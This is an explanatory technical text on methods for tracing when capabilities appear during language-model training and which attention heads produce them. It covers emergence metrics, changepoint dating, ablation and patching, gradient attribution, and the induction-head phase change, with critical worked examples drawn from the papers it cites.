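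Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a continuous substitute for exact match when answers are several tokens long. They take the loss on the worst token of each answer and average it over the test set. As with exact match, one bad token ruins the answer's score, but there is no threshold. Training runs that differed only in their seed still split into a successful group and a failing group on this measure, which would be hard to explain by thresholds.

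Barez and colleagues conclude in their survey that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. They regard it as an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, also suggests varying the prompts, separating easy cases from hard ones, and removing any worked examples from the prompt. If a jump disappears when the worked examples are removed, it may reflect the model's ability to read the test's format.

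### How an average can hide jumps

Conversely, a smooth curve can hide sudden changes. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of example, and the loss on each drops by 1 nat within 100 steps, one kind after another over 10,000 steps. The average loss then falls in a straight line, by 0.01 nats every 100 steps.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for drops of this kind without deciding beforehand which skills to test. Their first approach was to record the loss on each token separately and group tokens whose losses fell at similar times. But one token can depend on several skills, so they also split each token's loss by direction in weight space. Between two checkpoints the weights move a short distance, and the part of the loss change due to movement along a direction *b* is roughly

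(slope of the loss along *b*) × (distance moved along *b*).

The researchers chose directions in which the loss surface curved most sharply at successive points in training. They summed the changes in each token's loss along each direction over training, with a correction for curvature. This gave one curve for each token and direction, and they then grouped tokens with similar curves.

They tried this first on a model of 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers, a task where they knew what each token required. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions but did not identify carrying: in the best group, 51% of tokens involved a carry. Grouping along individual directions raised that figure to 97%. The average loss levelled off at about step 1,000. After that, 36% of the groups found along individual directions had what they call a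 hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. In this experiment, they therefore had to split up the movement of the weights as well as separate the examples. The choice of directions also mattered, because grouping along random directions identified carrying almost as well, at 90%, but only 3% of those groups had a late breakthrough.

In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 retained directions had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. In one group, the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Ordinary English has no answer key, so these labels are harder to check than the carries.

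Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough by the largest change in slope, comparing the 100 steps after each point with the 100 before. Every curve has a largest change in slope, even a very gentle one, so the 36% counts groups whose largest change came late, whether or not it was abrupt. As printed, the formula also picks out the end of a fall in loss. Applying it to the loss with its sign reversed finds the start.

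A drop in loss along one direction also may not change the model's behaviour, because movement in other directions can cancel it. The method is most useful for suggesting what to test. For example, after finding carrying this way, a researcher could build a test set of sums with and without carries to date the skill directly. The method also needs much denser checkpoints than most public suites provide. For the addition model, the loss was measured every 5 or 20 steps (the paper gives both figures).

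### Thresholds, curves and changepoints

The simplest rule is to date a behaviour to the first checkpoint at which its score passes a **threshold fixed in advance**, such as 80%. Fixing it in advance matters because there are so many alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 model families. Of the resulting 88,000 or so combinations (they put it at about a million), a few would show a jump by chance.

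Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of threshold on their 91 tasks. With a fixed threshold of 80% accuracy, different models learned the tasks in a similar order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. Agreement dropped substantially when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score. Liu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can reach most of its own low maximum early without being able to do the task. Fixed thresholds also have a problem, because some models never reach them. The study put all such tasks together at the end of the order. If most models fail the same hard tasks, this raises the correlation without providing any information about timing.

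A score can also cross the threshold once by luck and fall back. Requiring two or three consecutive checkpoints above the threshold avoids dating the behaviour from such a crossing. Reporting dates for thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% shows how much the date depends on the threshold.

A **fitted sigmoid** uses the whole curve. The researcher fits

score(*t*) = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−β(*t* − *t*₀)))

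where *t*₀ is the midpoint and β the steepness. The rise from 10% to 90% of the way up takes 4.39/β steps. With β = 0.01 per step, for example, it takes 439 steps. In most of a Pythia run, that whole rise would fit between two checkpoints, and every steeper curve would fit the data about equally well. The fit then gives only a minimum for the steepness. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, suggests a useful check, which is to fit a plain step as well and claim a true step only if it does clearly better than the sigmoid.

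**Changepoint detection** divides the series into segments so that the scores in each segment are as close as possible to their own average. A penalty for each extra segment limits the number of segments. Rahbar applied PELT, a standard algorithm for this, to Pythia-410M and reported a change at step 256 in how abruptly a probe's accuracy rises from early layers to late ones. The measure was the steepness of a sigmoid fitted across the model's *layers*, which averaged 39.6 before the change and 66.0 after.

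By Rahbar's width formula, those values correspond to rises within 0.11 and 0.07 of a layer, which are impossible to tell apart with one measurement per layer. Unless the steepness is actually per unit of total depth, the changepoint may reflect the curve fitting more than the model.

Changepoint methods can also find a break where there is none. The scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 rise in a straight line, but splitting them in the middle cuts the squared error by 77%, so with a small penalty the algorithm will report a change there. A straight-line fit has no error here, so comparing the two fits would catch the mistake.

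### Binary search and skills that disappear

Testing all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model can be slow, mainly because of the downloads. Baherwani and colleagues used binary search instead. They first checked that the last checkpoint gave the right answer, then tested one near the middle and continued in the earlier half if it was right or the later half if it was wrong. This takes about eight tests. They define the point of emergence as the first step at which the correct token is the model's top choice.

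The search works only if a model never loses a skill once it has learned it. Suppose a model answers correctly from step 2,000 to step 4,000, fails from 5,000 to 39,000, and is right again from 40,000 on. The search would test these checkpoints:

66,000 (right), 28,000 (wrong), 47,000 (right), 37,000 (wrong), 42,000 (right), 39,000 (wrong), 40,000 (right).

It would date the skill to step 40,000, even though the skill had first appeared at step 2,000. A milder version of this error can happen when accuracy dips below chance before it rises, as Dahiya and Blondin found on a name task in Pythia-160M. The model may get some prompts right by luck, then wrong, then right again.

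Baherwani and colleagues say they checked that the models didn't lose skills, but they give no figures. This is of some concern because the smaller PolyPythias models they used got worse at other tasks late in training. Their search starts from the last checkpoint, so a small model that learned a task and then lost it would count as never having learned it. Also testing every tenth checkpoint would take about 15 more runs and catch any long-lasting loss of skill.

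### Reporting the date

Baherwani and colleagues report the midpoint between the last failing checkpoint and the first passing one. In the example above, that would be step 39,500, which looks more precise than it is. Reporting the interval is better, as in "between steps 39,000 and 40,000, or 82 and 84 billion tokens". If the intervals for two runs overlap, the researcher cannot tell from the data which run learned the behaviour first. The interval leaves out uncertainty from the choice of prompts, which the researcher can estimate by resampling the prompts and dating the behaviour again each time.

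A change can look more or less sudden depending on the time axis, as with the attention sinks in OLMo 1B. The table gives the share of the plot's width that three changes would take up in a run of 143,000 steps, with the logarithmic axis starting at step 1.

| Change lasts from | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| Step 50,000 to 100,000 | 35% | 5.8% |
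| Step 100,000 to 101,000 | 0.7% | 0.08% |

On a linear axis, the first change looks abrupt and the second gradual. They look equally wide on a logarithmic axis because the step number doubles during each. Both axes are valid, so a report of a sharp change should include its length in steps and the ratio of its last step to its first.

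## Measuring which heads matter at each checkpoint

Knowing when a behaviour appears during training does not show which heads produce it. Pythia-1B has 128 heads at each of its 154 checkpoints, so researchers usually start with scores that take little compute and describe which tokens a head attends to and what it outputs. They then intervene on the heads that score highly.

### Scores that describe a head

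The **prefix-matching score** is the average attention a head places on the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. For example, if four random tokens are repeated once, as A B C D A B C D, the score includes the head's attention from the second A to the first B.

| Current token | Token it should attend to | Attention there | If attention were uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (position 5) | B (position 2) | 0.70 | 0.20 |
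| B (position 6) | C (position 3) | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| C (position 7) | D (position 4) | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| D (position 8) | A (position 5) | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The score is (0.70 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.65. A head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.16 on this sequence, but only 0.014 on a sequence of 50 tokens repeated once, so longer sequences make the two heads much easier to tell apart.

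*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) used four copies of 50 random tokens and averaged the score over five such sequences. About 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more. With four copies, a token can have up to three earlier occurrences. Adding up the attention weights for all of them keeps a perfect head's score at 1, whereas averaging the weights would cap it at 0.5. Olsson and colleagues describe the score as attention to the token *before* the earlier occurrence, which is probably a slip because it conflicts with what an induction head does.

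**Selectivity** compares attention to the target with attention elsewhere. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, defines it as

attention to the target ÷ (1 / (*T* − *k*))

for *T* tokens and *k* target positions. With 256 tokens and one target, this can't exceed 255, yet the paper reports values above 20,000 for previous-token heads. Such values are possible if the code divides by the head's measured attention to the other positions. On that version, a head with a weight of 0.90 on the target scores about 2,300 and one with 0.99 scores about 25,000. The score grows elevenfold while attention to the target rises by a tenth, so it is worth recording the raw attention as well.

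The **copying score** concerns what the head writes. Multiplying the embedding, value, output and readout matrices gives one large matrix that shows how attending to each token changes every logit. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses the eigenvalues λ of this matrix:

copying score = Σλ / Σ|λ|

Positive eigenvalues mean that attending to a token tends to raise that token's own logit, and an ideal copying head scores 1. The score can be computed without running the model on any text, but it treats the head as if it read raw embeddings, with no layers before it. Early in training, the score can also change because the readout changes, even if the head does not. Many heads unrelated to induction also copy well, which is why the Llama study used only prefix matching.

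**Attention entropy**, −Σ *a* ln *a* over the attention weights *a*, is 0 when a head puts all its attention on one token and ln *n* when it spreads attention evenly over *n* tokens. It measures how concentrated the attention is, regardless of which tokens receive it, so a head that attends mostly to an attention sink also has low entropy. Baherwani and colleagues averaged attention over many examples before taking the entropy. This works for their synthetic task because the right positions are always the same, but an induction head's target position changes between prompts. If an induction head attends only to position 10 on half the prompts and only to position 40 on the rest, its entropy is 0 on every prompt but 0.69 on the averaged pattern.

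The **participation ratio** measures how varied a head's output is across prompts. Xu stacks the outputs at one position into a matrix with a row per prompt, finds its singular values σ, and computes

*pᵢ* = σᵢ² / Σσ², participation ratio = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*).

The ratio is 1 if all the outputs lie along one direction and 20 if they vary equally along 20 directions. (The name more often refers to 1/Σ*p*², which gives different values.) In a small model that Xu trained, the ratio for four heads rose from about 2 to about 22 as they learned to retrieve a word from earlier in the text. But first-layer heads in Pythia start near 60 with random weights, so a high ratio alone doesn't show that a head has learned anything.

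### Removing or replacing a head's output

Every intervention on a head follows the same steps:

1. Run the checkpoint on the test prompts and record the logit difference, loss and accuracy.
2. Choose a vector to put in place of the head's output, either at one position or at all of them.
3. Run the prompts again with that vector in place and let the later layers recompute.
4. Subtract one set of results from the other.
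5. Do the same with random sets of heads, equal in number and taken from the same layers.

The choice of vector determines what the result means. Suppose that half the prompts have plural subjects, and that a head adds 5 to the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after a plural subject and 3 after a singular one. For a plural prompt, assuming later layers pass the change on unaltered:

| Method | What replaces the head's output | Change in logit difference |
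|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | −5 |
| Mean ablation | Its average over many prompts | −1 |
| Resample ablation | Its output on a randomly chosen prompt | −1 on average |
| Activation patching | Its output on the matching singular prompt | −2 |

The head favours "are" by 4 whatever the subject is, and only the remaining 1 in either direction relates to agreement. Zero ablation removes both parts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) supports using mean and resample ablation instead, because they remove only what varies across the prompts and keep the model closer to its usual activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes searching for the constant that gives the model the lowest loss, to minimise the damage from a badly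 chosen constant.

The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads from Llama-3.1-8B that mattered for school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between samples of questions. That model was fully trained, though. During training, the constant part of a head's output may grow or shrink, so a rising effect under zero ablation could reflect a growing constant rather than a growing role in the task. Mean ablation has to use an average from the checkpoint under study, because an average from another checkpoint would introduce differences between the two models.

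Patching can mislead if the replacement output itself promotes an answer. Dahiya and Blondin studied prompts like the one about Mary and John, where Pythia-160M at first prefers the repeated name. If they had patched in a head's output from a prompt about Alice, the preference for "John" might have fallen only because the patch promoted "Alice". They therefore patched in each head's average output over prompts with many different names, none of them repeated. They also checked that the preference for the correct name increased relative to both the repeated name and an unrelated third name.

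A control replaced the whole residual stream at the second "John" with random vectors of the same length. At step 2,000, the random vectors raised the logit difference by 0.92, compared with 0.95 for the patch from a matching prompt. The gain therefore came almost entirely from destroying what was at that position, rather than from the name in the other prompt.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues express their tests of necessity and sufficiency as percentages. For a base sentence with the subject "key" and a source sentence with "keys", they average the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are" over many such pairs and call the result the agreement gap, *G*. Then

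necessity = (G_base − G_ablated) / G_base

sufficiency = (G_base − G_patched) / (G_base − G_source)

G_ablated is the gap on the base sentence after mean-ablating a head, and G_patched is the gap after patching that head from the source sentence. In the finished Pythia-1B, G_base is 3.48 and G_source is −3.48. Mean-ablating one head in layer 13 leaves a gap of 1.15, so its necessity is (3.48 − 1.15) / 3.48 = 67%. Patching the same head gives a gap of −1.25, so its sufficiency is (3.48 + 1.25) / 6.96 = 68%.

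The rest of the model still runs on the base sentence and helps turn the head's output into a verb, so calling the head "sufficient" doesn't mean it could do the task alone. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) use a stricter test for whole circuits. They corrupt the connections outside the circuit and require the circuit to keep at least 80% of the model's performance.

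### Gradient estimates and when they mislead

Testing each of Pythia-1B's heads separately at every checkpoint takes 128 × 154 = 19,712 runs through the prompts. Gradient methods estimate every head's effect at once. Michel, Levy and Neubig used an early version in 2019 to decide which heads they could prune. In effect, they multiplied each head's output by a factor of 1 and calculated how steeply the loss would change if that factor changed. They averaged the absolute value of this slope, so a head that harmed the predictions could score as highly as one that helped.

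Attribution patching keeps the sign and allows any replacement. For a measure *m*, such as the logit difference, and a head output *h*,

estimated effect = (h_new − h_old) · ∂m/∂h.

At each checkpoint, estimating every head takes two forward runs, one on each prompt, and one backward run. All 154 checkpoints therefore take 462 runs. The formula assumes that the slope stays the same between the current output and the replacement.

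Gradient estimates assume a constant slope, which can fail badly in attention. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the first has a score 10 higher than the second. Softmax gives the first a weight of 0.99995, where the slope is only 0.000045. If an intervention lowered the score difference by 20, nearly all the attention would move to the second token, but the gradient estimate of that change would be only 0.0009. *AtP* (2024) identifies this as a source of missed components. It proposes computing the change in attention exactly and using the gradient only to estimate the effects of that change on later computation.

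Gradients can also vanish when two tokens carry the same information. The slope of the output with respect to the attention score of token *j* is

sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ),

where *s* are the attention weights and *g* shows how much the output would change with each weight. If "Mary" occurs twice and either mention would do, the two *g* values are nearly equal and the slope is close to zero. Attention that leaves one mention goes to the other. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair and changes the gradient calculation to compensate.

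Other recent methods try to reduce these errors. Tigges and colleagues use a version of attribution patching that takes gradients at several points between the two inputs, because patching each connection separately would be too slow. Yao and colleagues use relevance patching, which freezes each nonlinear function at its current behaviour before taking gradients. They use the result to shortlist neurons, then confirm the shortlist by intervention. For attention heads, they intervene directly, without estimating first. The method in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) flattens the softmax during the backward pass so that its gradient doesn't vanish.

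Saturation is a particular concern in checkpoint studies because it can change during training. Attention is often diffuse at first and sharpens as a head forms. A previous-token head affects the answer through the keys of an induction head, so once the induction head's attention is very sharp, the gradient estimate of the previous-token head's importance could fall while its real importance rises. Researchers can check for this by running the actual interventions at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint and seeing whether they rank the heads in the same order as the gradients do.

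### Why a group can matter more than its members

Xu's small model shows how much a ranking of single heads can miss. The 51-million-parameter model was trained on simple stories mixed with a retrieval task, in which it must recall a secret code given earlier in the text. Xu calls this task a probe, so "probe accuracy" here means how often the model itself gives the right code. At step 4,000, Xu zero-ablated the four first-layer heads that stood out by their participation ratio.

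| Heads removed | Probe accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | |
| Head 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 |
| All four | 0.151 | 0.692 |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 0.847 | −0.004 |
| All 16 heads in the layer | 0.129 | 0.714 |

The accuracy drops from removing each of the four heads separately add up to 0.366, about half the drop from removing them together. Head 3 looks no more important on its own than a random set of heads from the layer, since removing either left accuracy at 0.831. Removing the four main heads raised the model's loss on ordinary text by 0.12 nats, and removing the four control heads raised it by 0.10. The two groups therefore matter about equally for general prediction, but the main heads matter much more for this task.

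The paper reports inconsistent baselines. One caption gives accuracies of about 0.96 and 0.20 for the same test, though the drop is large with either set of figures.

One explanation is redundancy. If two heads each deliver the code and the model needs only one copy, removing either head has no effect, but removing both makes the model fail. Another is that accuracy changes only when the right code loses its lead. Suppose the right code leads its nearest rival by 3 logits and each of four heads contributes 1. Removing one head leaves a lead of 2, so the answer is still right, but removing all four puts the right code 1 logit behind. No head compensates for another in this example, and the logit difference would show four equal effects. Xu reports accuracy for this experiment, so the figures are consistent with either explanation.

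They also don't show that all four heads are needed. Removing head 3, for example, might add nothing to the effect of removing the other three. To find out, a researcher would remove three heads at a time, leaving a different one in place each time.

Heads that work in sequence produce the opposite error. An induction head needs a previous-token head, so removing either could destroy the behaviour, and the drops from removing each separately would add up to twice the drop from removing both. The same dependence makes it harder to find heads by adding them one at a time, because adding only one of two heads that need each other may do almost nothing. Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from later in training into an earlier checkpoint, one head at a time, and kept the 16 heads with the largest effects. Their results improved as they copied the patterns of more heads together.

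Testing every group is impractical, since 128 heads form more than 10 million groups of four. Descriptive scores can suggest which groups to test, but they can also miss heads that matter. In a second training run of Xu's model, removing the four heads picked by the participation ratio lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273. Removing the four first-layer heads from the original run, which the ratio had not picked in the second run, lowered it to 0.251.

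Random controls need the same care. In a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, Xu removed six selected heads and accuracy on an induction test fell from 16.1% to 0.85%. Removing six random heads from the same layers lowered it to 10.6%, a drop about a third as large. In the companion paper on circuit formation, Xu notes that the result from a single random control can vary by several percentage points when baseline accuracy is only 4% or 5%, and uses four to eight controls.

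### When attention patterns and ablations disagree

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, runs this kind of comparison, called a closure test, at checkpoints. Xu removes a group of heads by zero ablation, then removes five random groups of the same size, and expresses the difference in effect in standard deviations of the five controls. For the checkpoint tests, Xu took heads that belonged to a class at the end of training and removed the same heads from earlier copies of the model.

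| | OLMo 1B, step 1,000 | Pythia-1B, step 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Class at the end of training | First-token heads | Previous-token heads |
| Selectivity at this checkpoint (30 needed for the class) | 0.6 | 74 |
| Accuracy after removal, against controls | 6.1 standard deviations lower | 1.4 higher |
| Loss after removal, against controls | 0.4 standard deviations higher | 5.4 lower |

In OLMo, removing the heads that would later attend to the first token hurt accuracy even before they did so. In Pythia, the previous-token heads already had a sharp attention pattern, but removing them lowered the loss. Xu concludes that attention patterns and function develop separately, and that neither selectivity nor the participation ratio can confirm a circuit.

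The Pythia result fits the induction circuit, because a previous-token head can be in place before any later head reads its output. The OLMo result is harder to interpret. Xu describes it as function without form, but the ablation shows only that these heads were useful at step 1,000. They may have had a different function then, which they lost when they became attention sinks. A test of the later function would need a measure specific to it.

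Both papers are single-author preprints. With only five controls, a group with no special role would do worse than all of them one time in six. If the control effects follow a bell curve, a difference of 6.1 standard deviations estimated from five values would occur by chance roughly 1 time in 200, not the one in a billion that "six sigma" suggests. Xu also reports eleven such tests, which makes it more likely that at least one difference arose by chance. As written, the procedure draws controls from any layer, so the difference could partly reflect which layers the chosen heads are in.

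The results table omits the size of each group, which also matters. More than two thirds of OLMo 1B's heads end up in the first-token class, leaving too few others for a control group of equal size, so Xu must have tested only some of the first-token heads.

The same table also gives the effects only in standard deviations, without the raw changes, which makes them hard to judge. Xu explains the problem in another test, where a group's effect on loss came out at 36 standard deviations mainly because the five controls happened to be nearly identical. The raw effect was smaller than another that came out at 1.8 standard deviations.

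Relying mainly on the correct token's logit, as Xu recommends, is risky because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In one test on the fully trained Pythia-1B, removing nine heads lowered the correct token's logit by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05 nats. Loss is the log of the sum of all the exponentiated logits, minus the correct token's logit, so the log of the sum must have fallen by 2.95. Nearly all of the drop was therefore shared with the competing tokens. The heads did matter, since accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, but the logit difference between the correct token and a specific wrong answer would have been a fairer measure of how much.

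### Which heads to follow, and on which prompts

Xu selected heads at the end of training and traced them back through earlier checkpoints. This shows when those heads began to matter, but it can't find heads that mattered only early on. Yao and colleagues instead rescored every head at each checkpoint, which is how they found that control of agreement moved from one head to another in Pythia-1B.

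Reselecting heads can be unreliable when the model can't yet do the task, because there is little behaviour to explain and heads may rank highly by chance. Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits afresh at each checkpoint and warn that circuits found before a model performs well are generally not meaningful. It makes sense to select heads at several checkpoints, including one soon after the behaviour appears, and then test every selected group at every checkpoint.

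Dividing a head's effect by the model's current performance can reverse the apparent trend. Suppose removing a head lowers the logit difference from 0.5 to 0.1 early in training and from 4 to 3 later. The head's effect has grown from 0.4 to 1.0, but its share of the logit difference has shrunk from 80% to 25%. Both are worth reporting, because the share alone would make the head's effect appear to be shrinking.

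The percentages become meaningless when performance is near zero and misleading when it is negative. In Dahiya and Blondin's model, the logit difference at step 2,000 was −0.753, and patching the second "John" raised it to 0.200. The necessity formula would give

(−0.753 − 0.200) / (−0.753) = 127%,

although the intervention *improved* the behaviour. At the end of training, the same kind of patch did great harm. Raw changes with their signs make such a reversal visible.

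**Selecting and evaluating heads on the same prompts** exaggerates their effects. If none of 128 heads had any effect and each measurement had random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest measured effect would typically be about 0.26. Yao and colleagues chose components with 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 192 others. Dahiya and Blondin picked heads on one set of prompts, ranked them on a second, fixed the selection, and then evaluated it with names and sentence templates that did not overlap with those used for the replacement averages. This separation matters more when heads are reselected at every checkpoint, because each selection is another chance to choose heads on the basis of noise.

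### Moving parts between checkpoints

Ablating a head shows what a checkpoint loses without it. Researchers test what an earlier checkpoint still lacks by inserting something from a later one.

| What moves | What the earlier checkpoint still supplies | What an improvement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | Values, output matrix and later layers | The model could use the information once the head read from the right place |
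| A layer's output | All later layers | Later components can already use what was missing |
| A head's weights | The head's inputs and all later layers | The rest of the model was ready for this head |

With an **attention pattern**, the researcher runs the same prompt through both checkpoints, saves the later model's weights A, and uses them in the earlier one:

W_O(early) · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(late) · W_V(early) · xⱼ(early)

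Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the missing performance this way and conclude that learning where to attend is the bottleneck. But the later model computed the attention pattern using all the layers before the head, so the pattern can reflect what those layers worked out. If a head attends to "Mary" because the later model has already worked out that Mary is the answer, the transplant gives the earlier checkpoint that answer too. An improvement therefore can't show that the earlier checkpoint needed only better query and key matrices in this head.

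*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) includes good checks of this method. Patching a checkpoint with its own attention patterns should change nothing, and it reproduced the original logits to four decimal places. Swapping patterns in a middle band of layers in the model Tulu scored 0.72 and 0.73 on two measures of how much behaviour moved with the patterns. Most random sets of layers scored between −0.29 and 0.14, but two sets scored 0.63 to 0.74, which broke the rule the researchers had set in advance. Both sets included layer 17, and further tests showed this layer had a large effect by itself. The researchers acknowledge that they found and tested this difference between sets on the same questions, so it still needs testing on new ones.

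Moving a layer's output from one checkpoint to another tests what the later layers can do with it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* put a trained layer's output into a network with random weights, and the highest prefix-matching score rose slightly, from 0.076 to 0.122. If the score had not changed, the reason might have been that the two checkpoints encoded the same information in different directions.

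When a head's weights are transplanted, the head has to compute its own attention from the earlier model's activations. Dahiya and Blondin moved a mature head into early checkpoints of three Pythia models and recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement in logit difference that came with further training. A successful weight transplant is stronger evidence about the head itself, because the later model's other layers contribute nothing directly. A failed one is much less informative, because the head may be irrelevant or may depend on inputs that the earlier model doesn't yet provide. Useful controls are to transplant other heads from the same late checkpoint, and to put the early version of the head into the late model to see whether the behaviour gets worse.

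## The induction-head phase change, worked through

The best-studied sudden change in language models is the formation of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues tracked it in 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. They call it a phase change because it happens within a small part of training. The term is an analogy to melting ice, and their argument does not rely on the physics.

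Olsson and colleagues also suggest that induction heads produce most in-context learning in models of every size. In-context learning means that a model adapts to the text in front of it without any change to its weights. The model usually predicts late words in a text better than early ones because it has more to go on. The evidence for the phase change is good, but the evidence for this broader proposal gets weaker as the models get bigger.

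### The in-context learning score

Olsson and colleagues ran every checkpoint on the same 10,000 texts of 512 tokens each and computed

in-context learning score = average loss at the 50th token − average loss at the 500th token.

They print the subtraction the other way round, which gives negative numbers, but quote the results as positive. If the loss is 3.5 nats at the 50th token and 3.1 at the 500th, the score is 0.4. The model then gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, taking geometric means. The two positions are somewhat arbitrary, and other choices gave much the same results. By the 50th token the language and type of document are usually clear, and the 500th is near the end.

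In models with more than one layer, the score was below 0.15 nats before the phase change and about 0.4 after it, where it stayed for the rest of training. Olsson and colleagues put the change between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, though for their small models they also give a range of 1 to 3 billion. They drew the window from the slope of the score and then looked at what else happened inside it:

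- **Heads.** Several heads' prefix-matching scores rose abruptly.
- **Training loss.** The loss curve had a small bump, where it fell faster for a while after having slowed down. This happened nowhere else in training.
- **Individual predictions.** The researchers took one token from each of the 10,000 texts and treated the list of losses as a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which points vary most, reduced this to two dimensions. Each model traced a path through the plane as it trained, and the path turned sharply during the window.

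One-layer models did none of this.

The researchers also looked at single words in the opening of *Harry Potter*. During the change, the models became much better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The mistake is more informative than the success because a copying rule explains it, whereas almost any improvement in the model could make "Dursleys" easier to predict. Olsson and colleagues present this single passage as an anecdote.

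### What the coincidence can show

More than 75% of the final score appears during the window, but there are several reasons not to credit all of that to induction heads.

The 34 models are not independent tests, because the researchers trained each one only once, and all models that shared a dataset saw the same examples in the same order. However, they found the same change in a second set of small models trained only on books.

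The timing is also much less precise for large models. The small models have a checkpoint every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, so roughly 40 checkpoints fall between 1 and 3 billion tokens. The large models have checkpoints only at powers of two. Most of them have only one checkpoint in that range, at 2.15 billion tokens, and the next two are at 4.3 and 8.6 billion, so two changes 2 billion tokens apart could look simultaneous.

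Learning-rate warmup is another complication, because the small models' learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with their phase change. Warmup can't be the whole cause, since one-layer models had the same warmup without a phase change, but it may have affected the timing.

Finally, something else could have caused both changes. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might develop a general ability to pass information between layers at this point, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form together. This can't be true of every specialized head, because Xu found that attention sinks form at a different time in models of around a billion parameters.

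Olsson and colleagues rated each kind of evidence for the claim that induction heads produce *most* in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and score change together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| A change to the architecture moves both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing the heads lowers the score | Strong | Medium | Not tested |
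| The heads also match abstract patterns | Not rated | Not rated | Plausibility only |
| The mechanism is known from the weights | Weak | Not rated | Not rated |
| Large models resemble small ones | Not rated | Not rated | Analogy only |

### Smeared keys

If induction heads cause the rise in the score, making them easier to form should bring the rise forward. The difficulty for a one-layer model is that the key at each position describes only the token there, while induction needs the token before it. Olsson and colleagues therefore mixed each key with its neighbour's:

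new kⱼ = σ(α) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position *j*, α is a number each head learns separately, and σ turns α into a fraction between 0 and 1. The resulting keys are called smeared keys.

In the Dursley sentence, suppose the query from the second "Durs" has a dot product of 10 with an ordinary "Durs" key and 0 with every other key. If σ(α) is 0.1, the key at the first "ley" is nine tenths the ordinary "Durs" key, so "ley" scores 9, while "Durs" itself scores only 1. The head therefore attends to "ley" without a previous-token head.

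With smeared keys, one-layer models did go through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than ordinary ones. This is better evidence than the coincidence, because the researchers changed only the keys and otherwise trained the models in the same way. It also shows that the score can rise without a second layer.

Smeared keys help with anything that depends on two neighbouring tokens, such as recognizing a two-token name, so the change is not specific to induction. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large rise in the score, and that bigger models may have other mechanisms. They report smeared-key results only for one- and two-layer models.

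### Removing the heads

The strongest evidence comes from ablation. Olsson and colleagues set one head's output to zero but gave all later heads the attention patterns they had in the intact model. This method hides a previous-token head's contribution to induction, because the induction head still attends to the right place when the previous-token head's output is removed.

In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for nearly all of the in-context learning score from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The researchers also tested whether removing a head undid the phase change's effects beyond the in-context learning score. They recorded how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed between the start and end of the phase change, and treated these changes as a vector. Removing an induction head moved the losses in the opposite direction.

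Removing most of the other heads raised the score, which shows a weakness in the measure. Suppose an ablation raises the loss at the 50th token from 3.5 to 4.0 nats, and at the 500th from 3.1 to 3.4. The model is worse in both places, yet its score rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues think the score rises because the context can supply words that the damaged model can no longer predict in other ways. It is better to report both losses along with the score.

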